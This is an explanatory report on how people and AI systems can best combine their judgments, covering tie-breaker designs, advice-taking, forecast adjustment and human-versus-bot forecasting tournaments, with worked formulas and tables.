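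In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), one person and the AI answer a question without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person answers the same question, and that answer is final.

Let p be the accuracy of each person and q the accuracy of the AI, and assume that all their errors are independent. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the tie-breaker is right too:

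accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

The average number of people needed is one plus the chance of a disagreement:

people needed = 2 − [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

To see when this beats the AI alone, note that the AI's answer always stands unless both people reject it. They are right to overrule it with probability p²(1 − q) and wrong to do so with probability (1 − p)²q. The method therefore improves on the AI only if p²(1 − q) is larger than (1 − p)²q, which is the same as

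(p / (1 − p))² > q / (1 − q)

Overruling the AI when two people independently disagree with it improves accuracy only if the square of each person's odds of being right exceeds the AI's odds. Someone who is right 65% of the time has odds of 1.86, or 3.45 when squared, which is slightly more than the 3.35 odds of an AI that is right 77% of the time. In 100 cases, the people overrule this AI about 19 times, correctly in 9.7 and wrongly in 9.4, which raises accuracy from 77% to about 77.3%. The second person is consulted only if the first disagrees with the AI, so the method uses an average of 1.42 people per case. If the AI were right 78% of the time, the method would be slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

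The comparison with people alone is much more favourable. If three people with 65% accuracy voted, the majority would be right 71.8% of the time, and the vote would need an average of 2.46 people per case even if the third voted only to break ties. Replacing one of the three with a more accurate AI makes the majority right more often and reduces the human work.

However, two people often make the same mistakes, which leads them to wrongly overrule the AI more often. If the correlation between the two people's errors is 0.2 and the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs, accuracy in the example drops from 77.3% to 74.8%, below the AI's own 77%.

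Data from real decisions fit this pattern. *The hybrid confirmation tree* applied the method to six existing datasets on rearrest, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasting and skin cancer. The method beat a majority vote of three people in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But it was less accurate than the machine alone in every dataset, even for rearrest, where the machine was only slightly better than the people. People agreed with each other, and with the machine, more often than their accuracy alone would explain.

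The method also lets an organisation choose which kind of error to avoid. The machine usually produces a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as a yes. A yes requires both people if the cut-off is so high that the machine's output is always no, but only one person if the cut-off is so low that the output is always yes. A platform for which removing legitimate posts is a bigger problem than missing harmful ones could set a high cut-off for removal, although this might lower overall accuracy.

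### Letting someone else settle the disagreement

The usual alternative to the tie-breaker method is to show one person the AI's answer and let them decide. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the two in ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four datasets were medical. The other six covered the tone of beer reviews, the tone of book reviews, fake hotel reviews, deepfakes, news headlines and rearrest.

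For each case, the reanalysis took people who had answered without the AI, paired them in every possible way, and worked out what the method would have decided. It did not recruit anyone to break ties. A real tie-breaker might know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and so might take more care or start guessing who had said what. The reanalysis can't show how much that would matter.

The tie-breaker method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). But the method required an extra person in roughly 20% to 49% of cases.

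Most of the gain came from cases where the first person was wrong and the AI was right. People who saw the AI's correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time. The advice method did better when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. People kept their correct answer 80% of the time, while tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Tie-breakers would have been right about equally often in both situations if their errors had been unrelated to the AI's. The drop from 71% to 47% suggests that the AI tended to be wrong on cases that people also found difficult.

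Correct opposing advice made up 21% of all cases, and incorrect opposing advice made up 13%. Multiplying these shares by the rates above shows roughly how many disagreements each method resolves correctly.

| How disagreements are settled, per 100 cases | Right when the AI is right (21 cases) | Right when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total right, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person's answer always stands | 0 | 13 | 13 |
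| The first person decides after seeing the AI's answer | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A tie-breaker decides | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| The AI's answer always stands | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The tie-breaker settles 3.5 more disagreements correctly than the advised person does, close to the 4.45 points that Berger and colleagues estimated with a separate statistical model. But on these averages the tie-breaker does no better than always following the AI. The results varied by dataset, and in some of them both methods beat the AI alone. Since a tie-breaker may add little or no accuracy over full automation, the main reason to prefer one may be that at least one person has independently reached every final answer.

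### Telling good advice from bad

People may use advice badly because they can't tell when it is right, or because they are too reluctant to take any. Berger and colleagues separate these with signal detection theory, which researchers use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. Let H be the share of correct opposing advice that a person adopts and F the share of incorrect opposing advice. The accuracy of a person with an AI adviser is then

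accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

The formula for a tie-breaker is the same, except that p replaces both H and 1 − F. An advised person has to judge which of two answers is right, while a tie-breaker only has to answer the original question.

The model describes the advised person with two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and a positive c means they tend to reject advice whatever its quality. The average rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people in these datasets could barely tell good advice from bad and took too little advice. Someone with a d′ of 1 and a c of 0 would adopt 69% of correct opposing advice and 31% of incorrect opposing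 advice.

The model correctly predicted which method would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons. According to the model, the remedy depends on the task. For the hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, people could have matched the tie-breaker method just by taking more advice. For the book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, they would have needed to become much better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

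### Where the tie-breaker method failed

Berger and colleagues also tested 16 conditions in which people saw explanations, the AI's stated accuracy or both. The tie-breaker method was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those last three all involved fake hotel reviews, where a tie-breaker did little better than chance.

On the hotel reviews, the results also depended heavily on what people knew about the adviser. In the main comparison, the tie-breaker method beat advice by 6.6 points, its largest gain in any dataset. When participants saw the AI's answer together with its accuracy, advice won by 6.0 points. A published record of accuracy is cheaper than a second reviewer, and it may also work better where the AI is far better than the people.

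A weak tie-breaker can be a problem even in a generally competent group. In the five datasets where the same people answered with and without AI, Berger and colleagues divided the people into three groups by accuracy. Adding a tie-breaker from the lowest group gave results 1 to 3.3 points worse than giving the first reviewer AI advice. A tie-breaker from the highest group gave results 5.6 to 17 points better than advice, with the largest gains for the weakest first reviewers. An organisation with few experts should therefore have them settle disagreements.

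The tie-breaker method's errors also follow the AI's more closely than do the errors of people with advice. When the AI was wrong, the method was right 11.9 percentage points less often than those people were. That may be acceptable when all mistakes are equally bad, but it would be a serious drawback if the AI's mistakes were especially harmful or fell mainly on one group.

### Is independence the reason it works?

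In several of the datasets, people in the advice condition already made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, so these results don't show that people should never see it. The rearrest, deepfake and one of the skin-cancer datasets used this order, and the tie-breaker method did better by 5.8, 4.6 and 4.7 points respectively, though the skin-cancer result is uncertain because it rests on only 24 images. In two other medical studies, clinicians assessed the cases without the AI's advice and later assessed them again with it.

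All these people gave a first answer that the AI could not have influenced. In the human-first sequence, the same person then decided whether to abandon that answer, while in the tie-breaker method, someone with no earlier answer to defend made the decision.

The tie-breaker also adds a second human opinion, which the advised person doesn't have. Some of the gain may come from that opinion rather than from taking the decision away from the first person. An experiment could separate the two effects by adding a second person to both methods. For example, two people could revise their answers after seeing the AI's, and a third could settle any remaining disagreement. Until someone runs that experiment, the 4.45 points measure the combined effect of several changes, including independence, a fixed rule and extra human work.

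An organisation can also run both methods on the same cases. If a moderator's first answer differs from the classifier's, the platform can let the moderator revise it, send the post to a colleague who has seen neither answer, and later compare the moderator's final answer with the colleague's.

### The average result of working with AI

The largest reviews of human-AI work mainly cover cases where an AI advises a person. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, including medical ones, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

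The review measures differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of the scores, so that results from different tasks can be compared. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which one that was. The combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better, but beat both by 0.46 when the person was better.

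Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 69%. When classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

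That may be true, but the weights for two estimates suggest a simpler explanation. Suppose everyone moves a third of the way to the AI's estimate, and the correlation of errors is 0.3. If the person's typical error is 15 and the AI's is 10, the person's error falls to 11.5, which is still higher than the AI's. If the person's is 10 and the AI's is 15, the person's error falls to 9.5, which is lower than either started with. People who never judged when to trust the AI would still produce the pattern in the review, because a small weight on the AI is about right when the AI is worse and much too low when it is better.

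The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and used AI agents to find the studies, extract the numbers and pool them. The October 2026 run included 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so errors in the extraction are possible. But the two reviews found the same pattern in different studies and largely different technology.

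Better AI alone has therefore not closed the gap. In the update, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the authors caution that other features of those experiments could explain this. The 2024 review found that people advised by an AI that outperforms them usually do worse than the AI alone. It did not compare human-first with AI-first sequences and had very little evidence on combining independent human and AI judgments, so it can't show whether a different order or a fixed rule would do better.

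### Testing whether people know something the algorithm doesn't

A person can be much less accurate than an algorithm and still have information that it lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome depends on two quantities. The algorithm uses the exact value of one but has no data on the other. The expert sees both, but notices only whether each is high or low and is somewhat erratic. The algorithm can easily be more accurate, yet the expert's answers reflect the second quantity, which no algorithm could recover from the data it has. A hospital letter explaining a defendant's missed hearing is information of this kind. Campagner and colleagues use the psychologist Paul Meehl's term "broken leg" for the uncommon cases in which such knowledge lets a person catch the algorithm's mistake.

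The 2023 paper proposes a test that compares cases with the same data. Suppose a sales algorithm has identical data on two shops, and a manager forecasts sales of 120 for one and 80 for the other. If the manager knows nothing beyond that data, swapping the two forecasts should be as likely to improve them as to make them worse. An analyst finds many such pairs, flips a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its forecasts, and calculates the total error. After 1,000 rounds of coin flips, the analyst counts the rounds in which the total error was no higher than that of the real forecasts. If there were only ten, the manager almost certainly had information that was missing from the algorithm's data.

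Exact matches are rare when an algorithm uses many facts, and pairing cases that are merely similar makes the test less reliable. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) instead group cases so that no algorithm in a given class can predict much about how outcomes differ within a group. If people's predictions are still related to the outcomes within a group, they contain information that those algorithms can't supply.

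In one of their examples, people looked at photographs of teams that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded. The best group of guessers was right 67.3% of the time. A model using 33 features of the photographs, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time. But among photographs that the model scored alike, people's guesses helped predict which teams had succeeded. The algorithms in this test were fairly simple decision trees, so a stronger model might have found the same clues in the photographs.

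Alur and colleagues also show how to use such information. Suppose an algorithm gives 100 events the same 40% chance, and 40 of them happen. A forecaster says yes to 40 of the events and no to the other 60, and 24 of the first group and 16 of the second happen. A rule can then give a probability of 60% when the forecaster says yes and 27% when the forecaster says no. The average Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.21, although the forecaster was wrong about 32 of the 100 events. Estimating the two probabilities requires enough past cases, but the forecaster doesn't have to be better than the algorithm or know when to override it.

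The test for extra knowledge can also be used with people who have already seen the algorithm's output. Copying that output can't make them appear to have extra knowledge, because it is calculated from the algorithm's own data. But copying can hide real knowledge if people drop a correct first answer in favour of the algorithm's. A poor result is therefore hard to interpret if people saw the output first, and answers recorded beforehand give a fairer test. The test is also harder to apply in courts because it assumes that decisions don't affect outcomes, whereas a judge who detains a defendant prevents a missed hearing.

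Extra knowledge is also useful only if it can change what someone does. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that the value of consulting a person equals the average loss avoided by switching to a better action after hearing from them. The forecaster's yes raises the chance of an event from 40% to 60%, which changes the decision of a company that acts at 50% or above. A company that acts only at 70% or above does nothing in either case, so it gets no practical benefit from the better Brier score. In one of the paper's simulations, human input greatly improved the predictions without changing any decisions, because one safe action was always best.

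The cases where human knowledge adds most to the algorithm's prediction may be ones where the decision is already clear. A reviewer with limited time will do more good on cases where a plausible human judgment would change the decision.

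## What happens when forecasters see a machine's forecast?

Forecasters who see a machine's forecast often change it without good reason, and those who have already made their own forecast tend to stay too close to their own. They do better when they start from the machine's forecast and change it only to account for information that wasn't used to make it. Much of the evidence comes from business, where people have worked with statistical forecasts for decades.

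### Adjusting a sales forecast

In many companies, software predicts each product's sales from its past sales. Planners then review the predictions, often in a meeting with colleagues from marketing, sales and production, and change some of them. The planners may know about things that past sales don't reflect, such as next month's promotion. Forecasters call these changes judgmental adjustment. The sequence is AI-first because the planners see the software's number before settling on their own.

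*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual sales at four companies. On average, planners' changes to the machine's forecasts improved accuracy at the three manufacturers, which made drugs, food and cleaning products, but not at the retailer. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts worse. Lowering a forecast was also much more likely to improve accuracy than raising it.

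*Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, an earlier working paper by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), reports that the three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The table shows how far these forecasts were from actual sales, as a percentage of those sales, before and after the planners changed them.

| Manufacturers' forecasts | Average error, software | Average error, after the change | Median error, software | Median error, after the change |
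|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by planners (4,013) | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Lowered by planners (3,392) | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

When planners raised forecasts, the median error fell slightly but the average error rose greatly, because some of the increases were far too large. The measure also favours lower forecasts, since a forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100% of actual sales, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. However, planners also chose the wrong direction more often when they raised a forecast (34% of the time) than when they lowered it (28%), and that comparison doesn't depend on how we measure the size of an error.

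Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, blame optimism about promotions and price cuts, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. They report that the manufacturers' changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points, and that the reduction would have been over 20 points if planners had been allowed only to lower forecasts. The second figure appears to cover only the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all the forecasts they changed, as the 3.6-point figure is, the reduction would have been about 9 points, still more than twice what the companies achieved.

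Small changes were often little better than guesses. When manufacturers' planners raised a forecast by less than the median amount, they chose the right direction 55% of the time, compared with 74% for larger increases. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners need strong evidence before they risk a large change but may make a small one just to show that they are doing their job. They also watched managers in review meetings find explanations for swings in sales that were probably random. If they are right about why planners make small changes, size is only a sign of how much the planner knows, and a company that banned small changes might get larger ones made for equally weak reasons.

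When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. But Fildes and Goodwin found that these planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent empty shelves, which is more than the company expects to sell. The planners still called this number a forecast, so other managers could easily misread it. The retailer's software was also weak. Assuming that sales would match the previous week's gave a lower average error than either the software or the planners. We therefore can't infer from one company's software how much planners would improve a better system's forecasts.

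*Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, describes a 2024 study of a large dataset from a range of companies. The study again found limits to what adjustment achieves, but it also found systematic errors that a company could correct.

Company records like these can show whether a planner's change to the software's forecast helped, but they can't show what the planner would have predicted without the software. The same limit applies whenever people see the AI's output before recording their own judgment.

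### Forecasting first and then seeing the model's number

Lim and O'Connor (1995), in *Judgemental adjustment of initial forecasts*, ran three experiments in which people made a forecast, received a statistical model's forecast and could then revise their own. How much the revisions helped depended partly on the model's reliability. Participants gave their own forecasts too much weight, a pattern called egocentric discounting that also appears in other advice experiments, and they did so more as the experiment went on.

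The students in Yaniv's date experiments never learned the right answers, but this problem can persist even with feedback. *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1998) reports that Lim and O'Connor's participants kept favouring their own forecasts even after learning how reliable the model was and how inaccurate their first forecasts had been.

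Forecasters can still benefit from a statistical forecast after making their own. Armstrong and Collopy describe an experiment by Carbone and Gorr (1985) in which 14 people forecast ten series of numbers and then used statistical forecasts to revise their answers. The revised forecasts were more accurate than the first ones.

Making a forecast might also affect how people later combine forecasts from other sources. Harvey and Harries (2004) studied this in *Effects of judges' forecasting on their later combination of forecasts for the same outcomes*, where "judges" means the people making the forecasts. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite the paper to support their view that people who already have an opinion make too little use of other people's opinions.

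In an experiment in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), people often ignored advice when they revised their own estimates, but they averaged when they combined other people's. They had received the same feedback about the accuracy of past judgments in both tasks, so a lack of information about the adviser can't explain the difference. This suggests that a company could have one person make a forecast and a colleague combine it with the machine's.

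A simple average might combine the forecasts just as well as a colleague would. In *Combining forecasts*, Fischer and Harvey found that people who learned the outcome after each combined forecast came to weight the separate forecasts appropriately, but applied the weights too inconsistently to significantly outperform a simple average. *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts*, which used 68 monthly series, also found that averaging forecasts worked far better than having people combine them unsystematically.

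Averaging has also worked outside the laboratory. Armstrong and Collopy analysed Sanders and Ritzman's studies of warehouse planners who knew their products well and forecast one day ahead. Averages of the planners' forecasts and statistical ones were about 15.8% more accurate than the typical forecast that went into them. This is an easier test than beating the best forecast, and for highly variable products the planners' own forecasts were best.

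Harvey (2005), in *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*, recommends averaging for this reason. He adds that people who do use their judgment should adjust the statistical forecast rather than make their own forecast first and revise it. This favours showing the machine's forecast first, but in the age-guessing experiments by Rader and colleagues, people were more accurate when they guessed before seeing advice.

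The difference may come from how much information a first answer adds. Someone who looks at a photograph forms an impression that the advice doesn't contain, and seeing a number first may distort it. A forecaster looking at a graph of past sales has little to add to a model that has already used the same figures, so writing down a forecast first may only give them a worse number to defend. This explanation is speculative, but it fits Harvey's further advice that adjustments are more likely to succeed when the forecaster knows something the model did not use.

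### Giving the machine the same weight every time

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) argue that people tend to blend their own prediction with the algorithm's and give the algorithm about the same weight every time, whether or not they have information it lacks. The paper calls this habit naive advice weighting.

Suppose a planner forecasts sales at two shops that normally sell 100 units each. The algorithm predicts 100 for each shop. The planner underestimates normal sales at 80 units but knows that a festival will add 60 at one shop. Without the algorithm, the planner would predict 140 for that shop and 80 for the other. With it, the planner averages the two forecasts for each shop.

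| Forecast | Shop with the festival | Shop without it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 100 | 100 |
| Planner alone | 140 | 80 |
| Equal weights | 120 | 90 |
| Algorithm, plus 60 for the festival | 160 | 100 |
| Actual sales | 160 | 100 |

The planner follows the algorithm too closely at the shop with the festival and not closely enough at the other. The weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't show that these mistakes are opposite. The best forecast for the festival, 160, is above both the planner's 140 and the algorithm's 100. Going from 140 to 160 means moving away from the advice, which gives a weight of −0.5. A researcher who saw only the three forecasts might think this was irrational.

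When Kovach and colleagues asked people to judge ages from faces, people changed their estimates more if the machine disagreed strongly. The planner's example also shows why this can be risky, since the planner and the algorithm disagree most about the shop with the festival, where the planner knows something important.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment where participants saw an algorithm's predictions while predicting demand for 20 products. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

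In a second experiment, the researchers told people what information the algorithm uses, though not necessarily how it works. This feature transparency reduced prediction error by 25%. In the example, a planner who sees that the algorithm uses past sales but no local events knows to adjust its forecast only for the festival.

A third experiment encouraged people to stop blending forecasts and to adjust the algorithm's forecast only for their private information. This reduced error by 34%. The two remedies address the cause of the problem more directly than advice to put more or less trust in the algorithm, which would improve the forecast for one shop and worsen it for the other.

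*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that a company ask planners how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information it doesn't use, instead of asking them for a forecast. The planner would answer "add 60" without having to estimate normal sales. The paper proves that when people's answers contain random error, this question leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a full forecast. A planner who knew what information the algorithm used could answer without seeing its forecast, so the company would get the planner's private knowledge without the risk of anchoring them to the algorithm's number.

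### When planners know that a forecast comes from AI

The source of a forecast can also affect how much people change it. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied a multinational retailer as it moved from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based system. They analysed about 575,000 observations from the retailer and ran two laboratory experiments.

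According to the abstract of McKinley, Brau and Aloysius's journal article, the retailer's staff made significantly larger changes to the AI's forecasts than to the older model's. In the laboratory, calling a forecasting system AI had no significant effect by itself. But in both settings, a system's performance affected how much people changed its forecasts, and they reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from AI. McKinley and colleagues think people expect more from AI and so are more disappointed when it performs badly.

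The laboratory results are better evidence than the field data about the effect of the "AI" label. At the retailer, the forecasting system changed along with its name, so staff may have been reacting to unfamiliar software or to different kinds of errors. The field data are still useful because they show what happened when a real company switched systems.

The results also cover how much staff changed the forecasts, and larger changes are not necessarily worse. Staff generally lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low, so a larger change to a bad forecast could improve it. They may waste time correcting a system that has already improved, although McKinley and colleagues found that people made smaller changes as performance got better.

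The retailer's staff were comparing one machine with another, so these findings are consistent with Logg and colleagues' experiments, in which participants gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's.

### Forecasting world events with an AI assistant

A sales planner usually receives a single number, but someone forecasting an election or an inflation rate can discuss the question with a chat assistant. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps by asking 991 participants six questions about future events.

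One group had an assistant with instructions based on the habits of "superforecasters", people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments. It was supposed to break problems into parts, distinguish degrees of doubt and look for errors in its own reasoning. The researchers instructed another group's assistant to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened. The control group had a less advanced model that did not give numerical predictions or discuss forecasts explicitly.

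Participants with either advanced assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers excluded one question that had an unusually large effect on the results. The gain was then 41% with the superforecasting assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. The researchers chose to exclude the question after seeing the data, so the 41% is weaker evidence than the original result. It is also hard to know how well either figure would apply to other questions, because the study used only six.

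Surprisingly, even an assistant with deliberately bad instructions helped. People may have ignored its worst predictions, or they may have benefited from the facts and arguments it gave with them. The comparison with a weaker chatbot can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show how the participants would have done with no assistant, or whether they would have done better by copying the stronger model's forecasts.

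Participants could consult the assistant at any time while they worked on a question, so this study does not test whether it matters if people form an opinion before or after consulting it. Some may have formed an opinion and then asked for criticism, while others may have asked for a number straight away. Schoenegger and colleagues describe both as possible uses. The gain of 24% to 28% therefore applies to having an advanced assistant available, not to consulting it at a particular stage.

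*Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes an experiment that would directly compare seeing an AI's forecast before and after making one's own, but Suffel has published only the design. Participants would make repeated forecasts in a task modelled on aviation, and some would receive a warning about the AI's accuracy. Suffel expects the order to determine which number people anchor on and the warning to affect how well they think the AI performs.

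Repeated forecasts are important because Lim and O'Connor's participants became more attached to their own forecasts over time, which a single trial would miss. Researchers can't calculate the weight of advice for people who see the AI's forecast first, so the fairest way to compare them with people who forecast first will be by the accuracy of their final forecasts, separately for cases where the AI was accurate and cases where it was badly wrong.

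### Keeping first forecasts private

Some forecasting methods require an independent first answer. In a Delphi panel, experts answer a questionnaire privately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then revise their own in one or more further rounds. This sequence is human-first, with the summary in place of a machine's forecast. The organisers can still average the first-round answers.

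A forecasting platform can do something similar by hiding the crowd's forecast at first. If it hides the forecast until each person has entered a probability, everyone makes their first forecast without seeing it. If it hides the forecast only for the first few days after a question opens, people who arrive later can see it before forming their own. The platform can hide an AI's forecast in either of these ways.

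The main statistical reason for hiding the number is that averages work best when people make different mistakes. If n forecasters each have a typical error of s, none of them tends to guess too high or too low, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, then

average squared error of the group's forecast = s² × [r + (1 − r) / n]

If ten forecasters each have a typical error of 10, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, their average has a typical error of about 6.1. Seeing the same AI forecast might reduce each person's error to 8 but raise the correlation to 0.6. The typical error of their average would then rise to 6.4, so the group would be slightly worse even though every forecaster had improved. An organiser who had stored the private first forecasts would still have the better average, and could add the AI's forecast to it once instead of letting it influence all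 ten people.

Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this problem and found no consistent evidence that their assistants made the group's combined forecasts less accurate. Whether a shared adviser does harm depends on how much it improves individual forecasts and how much more alike it makes their errors.

Hiding the machine's forecast on the platform can't guarantee that people forecast independently. They can ask a chat assistant before they enter anything, and if many of them ask the same one, their private forecasts may share its mistakes. An organiser who wants independent forecasts has to ask people not to consult an AI until they have submitted a first forecast, and can't easily check whether they complied.

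The person who combines the forecasts can also introduce bias. Armstrong and Collopy recommend deciding how much weight to give people and models before anyone sees the statistical forecast. The weights should come from research rather than the forecasters' opinions, and the organisation should record them so it can improve them later. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point. Armstrong and Collopy cite a 1989 study by Bretschneider and colleagues in which US states that used formal procedures to combine revenue forecasts were more accurate than states that weighted them subjectively. The states with formal procedures may also have had better forecasters or data, which could explain some of the difference.

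## Do human forecasts still improve on AI forecasts?

Human forecasts sometimes improve on AI forecasts, but not reliably. The best people and the best AI systems are now about equally accurate. In tests from 2025 and 2026, adding human forecasts to AI forecasts improved accuracy in some datasets but made no difference or reduced accuracy in others. People's contribution is also getting harder to measure, because they consult AI systems and AI systems read human forecasts.

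### A tie between professionals and bots

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks professional forecasters and AI systems (bots) the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question.

The score depends on the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question,

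bot team's score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 66%, the bots score −9.5. A gap of 0.26 points is what we would see if the professionals gave every correct answer 50.13% and the bots gave it 50%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, equivalent to 50% against 41%.

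The summer result is a statistical tie, though that doesn't prove the two teams are equally good. If they were, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. In the spring, when the professionals led by 1.25 points, the data were consistent with anything from a professional lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4. The scoring rule also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A team that gives 1% to something that happens, when its rival gave 50%, loses 391 points. Over the 99 questions of the spring round, one such mistake would have moved the average by almost four points.

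The professionals and the bots tied as teams. Individually, four of the ten professionals outscored every bot, down from nine in the spring. The team result also depends on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question.

AI systems did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. They took the top two places in September 2026, the first time an AI had won (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). In July, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. But the Cup has only about fifty questions, and winning against a large field usually takes some luck. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, although de Neufville works with a company that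 enters them.

Results are similar on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. But the superforecasters made those forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems have mostly answered later questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

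### Does pooling the forecasts still help?

If a person and an AI have the same typical error, a simple average of their forecasts has a smaller typical error than either, unless their errors are identical. When their errors have a correlation of 0.75, averaging reduces the typical error by about 6%.

Some of the correlation that Byun and Wilder found between human and AI errors is unavoidable. Suppose each event has a true chance of 50%, and a person and an AI each say 40% or 60% at random, independently of each other. Their errors still have a correlation of 0.96, because most of each error comes from how the event turned out. Averaging the two forecasts removes half of the error that better judgment could have avoided, but improves the Brier score only from 0.26 to 0.255. A high correlation may therefore mean that little avoidable error is left, rather than that people and machines reason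 alike.

Earlier studies found that combining human and machine forecasts improved accuracy. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament in which 1,085 people forecast 398 questions over eight months. A system that combined their forecasts with those of statistical models was more accurate than a human-only baseline. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), averaging an AI system's forecasts with those of a human crowd improved the crowd's Brier score slightly, from 0.149 to 0.146, even though the AI alone scored worse, at 0.179.

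Newer studies have calculated how much weight to give human and AI forecasts. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, combined an AI system's forecasts with prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events and a contract's price serves as a probability. They looked for the mix with the lowest Brier score and tested it on each question using weights estimated from the other questions.

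| Brier scores | Market price | AI system | Best mix | Weight on the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily traded markets (1,610 questions) | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 0.67 |
| ForecastBench markets (76 questions) | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.14 |

On the heavily traded markets, combining the AI's forecasts with market prices worked better than using either alone. On the ForecastBench questions, adding the market price made the AI's forecasts slightly worse, but with only 76 questions, the best weight for the market price could have been anything from 0 to 0.58. The AI's forecasts probably also reflected the market's information already. The AI scored 0.075 in a test where it was given the market price and 0.085 in one where it wasn't, and the table reports 0.075. That alone could explain a low weight on the market price.

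Other human forecasts have not improved model forecasts when combined with them. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) combined market prices with FluSight, an average of many influenza models. The combination with the best Brier score gave the market prices zero weight.

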